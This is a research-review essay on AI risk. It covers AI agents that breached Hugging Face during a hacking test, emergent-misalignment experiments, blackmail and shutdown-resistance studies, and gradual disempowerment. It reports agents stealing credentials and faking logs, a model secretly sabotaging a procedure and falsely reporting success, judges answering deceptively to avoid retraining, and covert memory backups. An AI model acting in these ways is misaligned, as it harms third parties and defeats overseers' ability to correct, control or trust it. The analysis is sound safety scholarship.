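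None of this shows that the agents valued power for reasons unrelated to the test. The collective was still mainly trying to fool the scorer, and stolen credentials might have helped with that. Training had also rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, so some may have done it out of habit, without any plan. Alex Turner has similarly argued about earlier models that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that nobody knows how to test reliably which one is at work. Even a model's written reasoning can leave its motive ambiguous.

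The evidence about self-preservation is unusual in that several agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. One coordinator approved such an experiment on the condition that the volunteer accepted "permadeath". Another agent had much of its budget left but believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway. It reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

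Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence allows for these sacrifices. He thought survival would matter less to software that exists in many copies, and survival is useful to an agent only while it can still advance its goal. The sacrifices count against the idea that these agents had picked up a human-like wish to live. They also suggest that agents can act for a group's benefit even when doing so harms them, which makes it more plausible that many copies could act as one player, as Salib and Goldstein assume.

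Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who is sceptical of instrumental convergence, argues that the agent didn't care about its own existence apart from its task, and that there is no evidence it resisted shutdown. OpenAI's account of its response doesn't mention any resistance either. But the incident was a poor test of whether the agents would resist shutdown, because those that stopped on 12 July seem to have had no warning and so no chance to resist. After Hugging Face revoked its credentials, some of the remaining agents waited or reported that the credentials no longer worked, but others returned to attacking OpenAI's internal software service and gained administrator access to it.

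The agents put a lot of effort into concealment, nearly all of it directed at machines. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 percent of the agents they studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests. The agents reasoned about this tampering as a way to deceive the automated scorer. They also often thought about how to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people. A system planning to keep power for the long term would have good reason to worry about people noticing. On the other hand, no agent in the transcripts reported the attack to a human, and only a handful considered doing so.

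On balance, the published record supports a limited form of the weak convergence claim. Access was useful for many purposes, and agents gathered it before they knew exactly how they would use it. The record contains no good evidence that they would have kept seeking power after the test ended.

### How much force the incident has by itself

The incident supports an argument for AI risk that doesn't use instrumental convergence as a premise. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and some models learn to complete them by forbidden means. When such models are good at hacking, those means can include attacks on other people's computers. Access to those computers has to be useful for the particular task, but it doesn't have to be useful for most other goals. The models don't have to be superintelligent either, since one of those involved was already on sale and the other was about the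 same size.

Logs and transcripts support each of these steps, so the argument is strong on likelihood. At the end of July, ndurner added that Anthropic had found three similar cases in its own tests, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic explained these cases differently, saying it had told Claude that the exercise had no internet access, so Claude took the real organisations to be part of it.

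The argument is less informative about severity. Hugging Face lost credentials and some private data, but nobody died and OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that another breach, at a bank or a hospital, could have more serious consequences. Such an attack could plausibly cross the thresholds in California's SB 53.

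Alexander thinks we can learn little from the modest harm in this case. He was responding in Astral Codex Ten to the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he understood to be saying that the incident should make people less worried. Alexander compares this to hearing a hurricane warning and then relaxing because the first cloud brings only light rain. The comparison works for capability, which will keep growing, but less well for motives. We know from past hurricanes that the worst is near the centre, whereas nobody has seen how the motives of AI agents change as they become more capable.

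It is also unclear how hard such incidents are to prevent. OpenAI found that restoring its usual instructions and software setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Omohundro allowed that designers might counteract the drives he described, and here fairly ordinary countermeasures had a large effect. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the credentials that started the attack. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

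But OpenAI could have intervened earlier. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. LeCun had argued in 2019 that people would correct a machine that misbehaved, and OpenAI eventually corrected this one, but only after it had harmed another company.

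### From incidents to catastrophe

The incident also provides some evidence about whether other values would restrain an AI system, as Thorstad thinks they would. More than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in, often after acknowledging that it was outside their task. One wrote that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack, so "We should continue." A few agents refused to join, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulation. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued its intrusion.

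This suggests that ethical concerns can be weak in a model that has learned to put success first, at least without the usual safeguards. The strong convergence claim goes much further, since it requires agents to accept the ruin of humanity. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything much worse in other circumstances.

Unless there is reason to expect an AI to keep seeking power, the harm from its reward hacking should usually stop when the task ends or when people discover the problem. Such harm resembles the fault in Carlsmith's electrical grid example, which hurts one town until engineers repair it. Society could suffer many such incidents, some of them deadly, and recover from each.

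The harm might last longer for two reasons. First, a task may have no natural end. These agents went on for days because they could never be sure the scorer would accept their work, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its count. Second, agents can pass access and knowledge on to later agents. OpenAI wiped the first message board in early July, but agents built another within days, and later agents found that one too and adopted its conventions. A group of agents could therefore keep its access for longer than any one of them had planned. In this case, though, they were using computers that OpenAI controlled, and it could shut them all down.

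Some safety researchers see a more direct route to catastrophe. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one we get. A post on Redwood Research's blog predicts that "the same kind of misalignment" will launch recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Models might cheat on AI research as they did on ExploitGym, for instance by producing wrong safety results that pass an automated check. Their developers could then place too much trust in a far more capable system.

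This could happen even if the models doing the research didn't want power. But a badly tested successor would cause an existential catastrophe only if it did something that people couldn't stop or undo. The usual reason to expect that is a tendency to seek power. So the argument that cheating could lead to catastrophe still depends on instrumental convergence, unless the successor has some other reason to seek power or people use it to do lasting harm.

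## Experiments on where harmful AI behaviour comes from

Experiments since 2025 suggest a possible source of harmful AI behaviour other than instrumental convergence. Training can give a language model hostile attitudes without the model reasoning that hostility would help it achieve a goal.

### Insecure code and bad car advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with code that contained a security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

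Most of the models' answers were still normal. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues judged 20 percent of answers misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the open Qwen models.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become hostile. Models fine-tuned on nearly the same insecure code as before mostly did not become hostile either when the user had asked for it as material for a security course. Because the code was so similar, the models seem to have learned from the difference in intent, since it is wrong to slip a flaw into a stranger's software but not to write one for a class.

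The effect doesn't require training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, but correct advice on the same subjects did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the loss of refusal training cannot fully explain it.

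Wang and colleagues then produced the effect by reinforcement learning, rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. The model still became misaligned on other subjects, even though a score contains far less information than thousands of written examples. The researchers suggest that the training drew on something already present in the model.

### The character explanation

The leading explanation is that harmful fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including cruel and dishonest ones, by predicting human writing. Developers then train it to play a helpful assistant. A helpful assistant wouldn't give dangerous advice on purpose, so rewarding such advice pushes the model towards characters who would. Those characters also behave badly in other ways. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026)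 describes them as malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and proposes that harmful fine-tuning also blurs the differences between the characters a model can play.

Wang and colleagues tested this by separating GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, or recurring patterns. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Some of the reasoning models wrote in their private reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

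Nadaf looked for the character before any harmful training. He recorded how the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model changed when he described the speaker of a text as reckless instead of careful. He then blocked that pattern of activity while fine-tuning the model on bad data, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the reckless pattern to a model with no harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

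These results come from a single model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the block may have affected more than the model's character. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the result of the security-course control. His models gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8 percent of the time after training on the security-course code, and 1.8 to 5.2 percent after training on the ordinary insecure code. Implied intent may therefore matter less in some models than Betley and colleagues' results suggest.

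The characters do seem to come from human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to these features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on questions and answers derived from the stories reliably made them misaligned, but fine-tuning on the stories themselves did not. It seems that a model has to be trained to answer as a villain, and that training it on stories about villains isn't enough.

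This explanation does not involve the model calculating that power would be useful. A model gains nothing by telling a stranger to rob a bank. A model that was scheming for power would also have good reason to hide its hostility, but these models show it to anyone who asks.

### Learning to cheat, and what else comes with it

No company would deliberately train its product on bad car advice, but reward hacking happens in ordinary training, so Anthropic tested whether learning to cheat could have a similar effect. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned.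 When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

The researchers then changed only how they described the cheating. The model showed much less of the wider misalignment when they told it during training that cheating was allowed, and the misalignment got worse when they strictly forbade it. This resembles Betley and colleagues' security-course control. The character explanation accounts for the result well, since someone who cheats with permission isn't dishonest. An explanation based on the usefulness of power accounts for it less well, because cheating earns the same reward with or without permission.

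Instrumental reasoning appeared once the model had a harmful goal. In one sample of its private reasoning, the model wrote that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers. It decided not to admit this, because Anthropic would shut it down, and made up a lie about wanting to help people. The goal came from training, but the reason for the lie would apply to almost any goal that Anthropic disapproved of. Character can therefore explain why a model has a harmful goal, and the weak convergence claim helps explain why the model hides it.

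It is less clear how often cheating leads to anything worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Anthropic got a more alarming result in 2026 when it trained a model called Hacker-Opus on many of its production tasks that were vulnerable to cheating. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in simulations the model escaped its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, much as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. It also gave advice on making biological weapons, which is unrelated to passing a coding test. Anthropic considers it plausible that its normal training could have produced a similar model if it had not worked hard to prevent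 reward hacking.

### Blackmail and shutdown

Other experiments seem to show AI models working out that they need to survive. In a scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when this was "the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals". VentureBeat reports that leading models resorted to blackmail 65 to 96 percent of the time when they faced both a threat of replacement and a conflict with their goals.

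Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would resist shutdown in a setup that didn't involve blackmail. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems, for example by disabling the script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

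Critics have offered several other explanations for these results. One is that the models' instructions conflicted, because Palisade had told them to solve the problems and shutdown would stop them from finishing. When Palisade added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When Palisade also told the models that this instruction took priority over all others, Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 percent. Palisade still found the results worrying and pointed out, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, that AI models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world.

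Researchers at Google DeepMind clarified the instructions further for three leading models. When they explained that the way to comply was to keep requesting the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted harder after hearing this.

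Conflicting instructions do not completely replace instrumental convergence as an explanation, though. Omohundro's chess robot also resists shutdown only because it would interrupt a task. Unlike the robot, the real models stopped when given a clear request. Following instructions seems to have been one of their goals, along with finishing the problems.

Another criticism is that the blackmail scenario was contrived. The emails contained a secret, a villain and a deadline, and a model trained to continue text might simply have continued them as a thriller. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers credited the animals with too many human traits, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and Summerfield and colleagues see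 the same risks in studies of AI.

If the models were only acting out a story, they should blackmail less when they believe the situation is real. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a test of this on a Qwen model trained to believe facts placed in a special part of its instructions. With no added fact and no assigned goal, the model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs. It did so in 8 of 120 when the special part said that the company and mailbox were real, in 13 when the general instructions said so, and in 20 when the user's message did. None of these is a clear change. Only giving the model a goal that put results above ethics clearly raised the rate, and only when the goal was in the general instructions.

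Anthropic obtained more direct evidence by suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent. For this model at least, suspecting a test seems to have improved behaviour, which is the opposite of what the story explanation predicts. A perfect test score can therefore overstate how safe a model is.

### What newer models do

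In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They looked for new failures in models available in mid-2026 and found several, many of them morally motivated.

In one simulation, an AI company planned to remove a model's ability to examine its own internal states. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as the research assistant, objected that this would stop the model from withdrawing its consent to further training, but the project lead overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced a file so that the procedure would do nothing, and reported that the run had succeeded. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, but they nearly always told the team. Kimi K2.6 was the only other model that hid its interference, in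 one of 20 runs.

In another experiment, models read 18 transcripts and judged whether an AI had obeyed its operator. In every transcript, Claude had refused on moral grounds, for instance because the operator wanted help with mass surveillance, so the correct answer was always "no". But the researchers told the models that their developer would use a "no" to train the refusals out of later models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong answer 85.6 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequences, so that a "yes" would weaken the refusals, its error rate fell to 16.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4 to 3.3 percent.

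This looks like the goal preservation on Bostrom's list, since the judges were trying to stop retraining from changing values they shared. But these were particular moral values, and the experiment gives no reason to think the judges would protect whatever goal they happened to have. Models from other companies gave the wrong answer much less often, 1 to 14 percent of the time. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these figures, because they chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about.

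The experiment also partly addresses the complaint about contrived choices, because some models deceived people even when they had an honest way to object. When the judges could decline to answer, most Claude models usually did, but Mythos Preview still gave the wrong answer 4.4 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 26.7 percent of the time.

A few of the newer results do involve survival. In a simulation where an operator was shutting down an agent, Gemini wrote that it couldn't "risk being deleted" and made a public backup of its memory. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it made a secret one. Some models protect other AI systems too. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI being shut down. All seven took steps to save it, including deception and disabling the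 shutdown. Saving another AI doesn't keep a model running or help it with its task, so sympathy learned from human writing seems a better explanation than instrumental convergence.

None of these simulations shows how often such behaviour happens in real use. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios to the models they tested. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini's output also included the suggestion that it might be taking a test, although the model hid its actions at about the same rate in the other eight.

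### Would a dangerous AI refuse to stop?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks whether such evidence shows that people couldn't switch off a catastrophic AI. He examines an argument with three steps: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations; some future systems probably will too, unless developers intervene; and some of those systems will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad thinks that opponents can accept the first two steps, but that the evidence falls far short of establishing the third.

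He focuses on Palisade's study, which he considers the most comprehensive. Its models were solving maths problems, so they harmed nobody by continuing. It was also only one study of one task. Most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and the DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance by explaining the request. The results for the other 12 models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

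The newer experiments answer some of this. They cover several tasks and many models, and the blackmail scenario involved serious harm to a person, though a fictional one. But they don't come close to showing that a model would let humanity perish. No experiment could put a model in a position to cause a real existential catastrophe, so the third step will always require some extrapolation. Researchers could learn more by testing whether resistance falls as the harm to people grows.

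Thorstad also explains why a request to stop should make a difference. His dog would like to eat something disgusting on a walk, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running but still shut down when asked, because it cares about what people want. The request is also evidence, since people who urgently ask an AI to stop have probably seen a danger that it missed. This second reason applies only if the AI trusts their judgement. Gemini knew that the project lead had considered and rejected its objection, but it went ahead because it trusted its own moral judgement more.

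Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár give a further argument for shutdown resistance by adapting the theorem of Turner and colleagues to training. They assume that an AI is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. In situations that training didn't cover, most of these functions can favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that AI models don't learn like this. A person who has learned not to steal won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one, and a language model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either.

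Emergent misalignment supports his reply, because it confirms that models carry lessons over to new situations instead of picking at random from every behaviour that fits their training. But it also makes the reply less comforting, because models can carry over bad lessons as easily as good ones. One model that learned to give bad car advice went on to recommend bank robbery.

Thorstad's conclusion matters partly because preventing resistance can reduce an agent's performance. One method trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter lives. In a simple game, pressing a button gives the agent extra time to collect coins. A normal agent learns to press it, but an agent trained with this method presses it in only about half of its games, so it collects fewer coins on average. If a clear request is usually enough to make an AI stop, developers may not need to accept this loss.

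### Seeking power too early

The classic argument predicts that a power-seeking AI, such as Bostrom's pi calculator, will wait until it can win, which gives humanity some time to prepare. Taylor argues in *Misguided power-seeking* (2026) that real models may not wait.

Taylor begins with motives that don't depend on power being useful. A model might seek power because it is playing a character who would, or because reinforcement learning rewarded it for gaining access to things and this became a habit. He adds that AI models have uneven abilities. They are very good at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as hacking, but much worse at judging whether an action helps a larger plan. A model could therefore carry out a dangerous attack as part of a bid for power with no realistic chance of success. A rational agent of the same ability would see that the bid was hopeless and not attempt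 it.

If Taylor is right, this danger comes earlier than the classic one, and it could shrink as models get better at judging their chances. He proposes putting more effort into limiting what AI systems can do, whatever their goals. That would also help against more rational systems later.

The parts of this argument have some support. Hacker-Opus shows that training can produce an aggressive hacker, and many of the agents at Hugging Face joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them. But in both cases the immediate aim was a better test score. Research on emergent misalignment doesn't establish a taste for power either. Wang and colleagues asked their models what they would do as ruler of the world, but counted an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious, illegal or unethical, and a wish for more power was not enough. Taylor's complete scenario, in which a model with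 a taste for power tries to seize it with no hope of success, remains a prediction.

The danger is also limited because a hopeless bid for power fails. It could still do terrible damage, as failed coups do, but people would remain in control afterwards and would know much more about what they were facing. Such a bid could cause an existential catastrophe only if the damage were irreparable.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reaches a similar judgement about systems whose main goal is to score well by the standards of their training. It considers them more likely than systems that secretly plan to take over, and easier to defend against at first. But it expects them to become extremely dangerous once they are far more capable than people.

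### How general, lasting and coordinated?

Experiments provide fairly strong evidence that training can give a model harmful motives whether or not either form of the convergence claim is true, and that it has done so in models well short of superintelligence. How much this supports the case for AI risk depends on how widely these motives spread, how long they last, and whether many systems would act on them together. Instrumental convergence would settle all three questions, because any agent with a lasting goal would have a lasting reason to want power. Researchers who don't rely on it have to measure each one separately.

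The motives affected the models' behaviour in some situations more than others. Even Betley and colleagues' models answered most questions normally. After further safety training, Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on programming tasks. A model like this is less dangerous than one that is hostile everywhere, but its developers are more likely to miss the problem.

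How long the motives last depends on what developers do about them. Wang and colleagues completely reversed the effects of the insecure code with only about 200 harmless examples, but Nadaf tried three ways of directly editing the misalignment out of a trained model, and all of them failed. Even an easy fix only works if developers know that a model needs it, which is harder to find out when the model lies about its goals.

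Emergent misalignment shows little sign of coordination. A model that praises a dictator in one answer and proposes a Ponzi scheme in the next isn't working towards anything. But copies of one model share a character, so they could act towards the same end without agreeing on a plan. Lynch and colleagues describe how this might happen inside an AI company. In their scenario, a research agent sabotages a training run because it objects to the experiment, and the AI judge that reviews its work shares the objection and reports nothing wrong. They have seen each failure separately, in different models, but not yet both together.

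## Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose control of their society even if no AI system had a harmful motive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through decisions that companies, governments and consumers each have good reason to make. There would be no attack, and perhaps no single day on which people lost control. Kulveit and colleagues still consider this an existential risk because they think the loss could be global and permanent.

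### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, states and cultures have reliably served human interests only because they need human participation. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Cultures need people too, because a way of life that leaves its followers unable to support themselves dies out with them. This need gives people power that doesn't depend on any law, since workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

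Suppose AI systems become better or cheaper at nearly all of this work. A company that keeps its human staff will lose business to a rival that replaces them, and a government that waits for human officials will fall behind one that doesn't. Managers and ministers who resist the pressure will tend to lose their positions to people who give in to it. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. A company can pursue profit as before, but without having to keep many people employed, healthy or content.

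### A state that no longer lives on wages

As a hypothetical example, suppose a state collects $60 billion a year in taxes on wages. A public health programme would cost $10 billion a year and, by keeping more people fit for work, raise wage-tax revenue by 20 percent, or $12 billion. The treasury would gain a net $2 billion a year, so even a finance minister who cared nothing for the public would approve the programme.

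AI then takes over most paid work. Wage taxes fall to $6 billion, and most of the state's revenue now comes from taxes on companies that own data centres. If the programme still raises wage-tax revenue by 20 percent, it brings in $1.2 billion and leaves the treasury $8.8 billion worse off. People value their health as much as before, but the minister no longer has a financial reason to protect it. If a data centre needs a town's water supply, the state now has more to lose by offending the company than by offending the town, and the residents can't threaten to strike because most of them have no jobs.

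*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the tokens of text that AI models process, compares this future to rentier states, which get most of their income from natural resources such as oil. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public services and jobs for citizens. But neither country lets its citizens vote their rulers out, so the comparison is stronger evidence for a loss of influence than for poverty.

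Norway is a counterexample. It was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. A state can therefore keep serving its citizens without needing their taxes if its laws, elections and habits are strong enough. *Position* recommends passing the tax early, while governments still have an incentive to do so.

### How losses in one area spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in the economy, the state and culture to reinforce one another. As companies earn more from AI and less from human work, they have more money to spend on lobbying for laws that favour automation. As people get more of their news, entertainment and companionship from AI, they may come to see human decision-making as slow and old-fashioned, which makes further automation easier to defend. Voters who want the government to protect their jobs must then work through a political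 system that these changes have already weakened.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines part of this process on a smaller scale by modeling a person who repeatedly consults an AI adviser. Each time, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done without it. This probability rises with use and falls with disuse, so an adviser with some influence can use it to gain more later. The model leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a different route. It therefore probably overstates how much control people give up.

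People who rely on AI can also lose their skills. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a study of endoscopists who used AI for 12 weeks to look for adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. When the AI was no longer available, their detection rate was 21 percent lower than before. The paper then builds a model which assumes that people need some existing ability in order to learn, need practice, and forget what they don't use. In the model, people keep their skills until AI capability passes a threshold of about 0.85 on the model's scale, after which they slide into a dependence that they can't easily reverse. The model also predicts that people would keep most of their abilities if they did 20 percent of tasks without AI. The exact threshold means little because it comes from the model's equations and not from observing a society.

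*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in people's real use of language models. It suggests that people will face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face it from independent AI agents. If such teams produced work that fitted human values less well but beat human-only teams on cost or quality, important work could drift away from those values while people were still doing part of it. The paper describes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything it measures, so its evidence about individual users can't establish that a whole society would lose control.

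### Two earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar process, which he called "going out with a whimper", in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that AI would make it much easier to achieve goals we can measure than goals we can't. For example, police could reduce the number of reported crimes by hiding information and suppressing complaints instead of preventing crime. People would fix many of these problems at first, but the systems would eventually become too complicated for people to reason about and correct.

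The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk involves a single overwhelming event, such as an AI takeover, that causes the catastrophe. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms build up until society passes a critical threshold. Her scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, which together make a collapse more likely. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe is also accumulative, but it doesn't have to end in a collapse. The economy could grow quickly while people lost their influence over it.

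### Could owners and voters stay in charge?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can lose their wages and still have income. Some people will still own companies, land and computers, and they can have AI invest their money. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income will go to human owners. If they do, developers can keep making more of them until competition drives their wages down to the cost of running them, or governments can tax those wages at more than 50 percent. AI might produce most of our culture, but people with money would still decide what to pay for.

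Davidson also doubts that the people in charge would let themselves lose power. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If their AI systems are honest, these people will get plenty of warning about where events are heading. He guesses that a future in which alignment works but every human loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

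David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, answers the point about ownership with a historical comparison. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned nearly all the land and had the best political connections, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to others. The comparison shows that owning the old economy doesn't guarantee a large share of the new one. But the people who overtook the aristocrats were other humans who kept what they earned. AI systems couldn't do the same unless they owned property, as Salib and Goldstein propose they should, or controlled it in practice. Davidson sees no reason why competition alone would lead to either, since an owner can leave every business decision to AI and still keep the profits.

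His objection offers much less reassurance to people who own little. He accepts that economic power could become extremely concentrated and that states could lose their incentive to look after ordinary citizens. People who own little would then have to rely on their votes. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) concludes that democracy is not the answer. It argues that votes would probably not be enough, because free elections have long coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and power.

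That conclusion goes too far, since democracies have introduced progressive taxes, public pensions and labour laws against the wishes of many rich people. But workers often won these reforms when they could also strike. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' central claim, although we don't know how much workers' votes would have achieved without the threat of strikes.

Davidson and one of the paper's authors also disagree about whether better advice would help people cooperate. Davidson expects it to, because only a few states and companies would have to agree, and they would deal with one another repeatedly. The author replies that even if everyone had a fully loyal AI representative, collective problems such as an arms race might remain unsolved. He isn't certain, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Nobody yet has good evidence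 either way.

### How much misalignment does the argument need?

Davidson thinks that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. Kulveit has replied that this depends on what "aligned" means. An AI system that did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection would prevent the problem. But a system that did what its developer wanted and approved of might not, because most developers are institutions with interests of their own. For example, AI systems could faithfully pursue a company's profits or defend a ministry's budget. These systems would not be misaligned in the usual sense, but together they could leave people with little influence.

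Davidson tries to build a stronger version of the argument and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, with hundreds of others adapting their models for particular markets. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down bad news, so companies sell more of these. People adjust their beliefs to justify what they are doing, and some decide that if an AI wants to use resources for something worthless, they have no right to object. Anyone who insists on truthful AI and careful planning controls a shrinking share of the economy.

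This version needs some misalignment, but much less than the power-seeking argument does. Thorstad's doubts about extreme misalignment don't apply to it, because the harm comes from slight misalignment repeated across an entire economy.

Davidson doubts that this middle level of misalignment would last. Millions of superintelligent AI systems could be working on alignment while the economy changed. If they were fairly well aligned, they would help fix the remaining problems. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, which would bring back the danger of power-seeking. But people might not use a technical solution, since customers who like flattery might not want an honest system. Davidson lists this as one way his scenario could still happen.

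### Is there time to correct it?

A slow process gives people longer to notice what is happening. Davidson argues that we will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it has begun, and may have powerful AI to help us respond, so most of the work on it can wait. A takeover, by contrast, might become obvious only when it is too late to stop.

Institutions often take a long time to adopt new technology, which could further slow the loss of human influence. But a government that takes ten years to adopt AI may take just as long to notice and correct a mistake.

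Jobs may also disappear suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and machines, finds that the pace depends on whether firms benefit from combining the two. If they do, they gradually reduce their share of human workers as AI improves. If each firm instead uses only people or only machines, steady progress in AI can change very little until production by machines becomes cheaper, and then the all-human firms suddenly go out of business. In that second case, stable employment would give little warning of the job losses.

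The most detailed sociological criticism is Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider feedback that makes the danger worse but ignore feedback that would slow it down. People usually resist when a technology threatens their livelihoods. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were.

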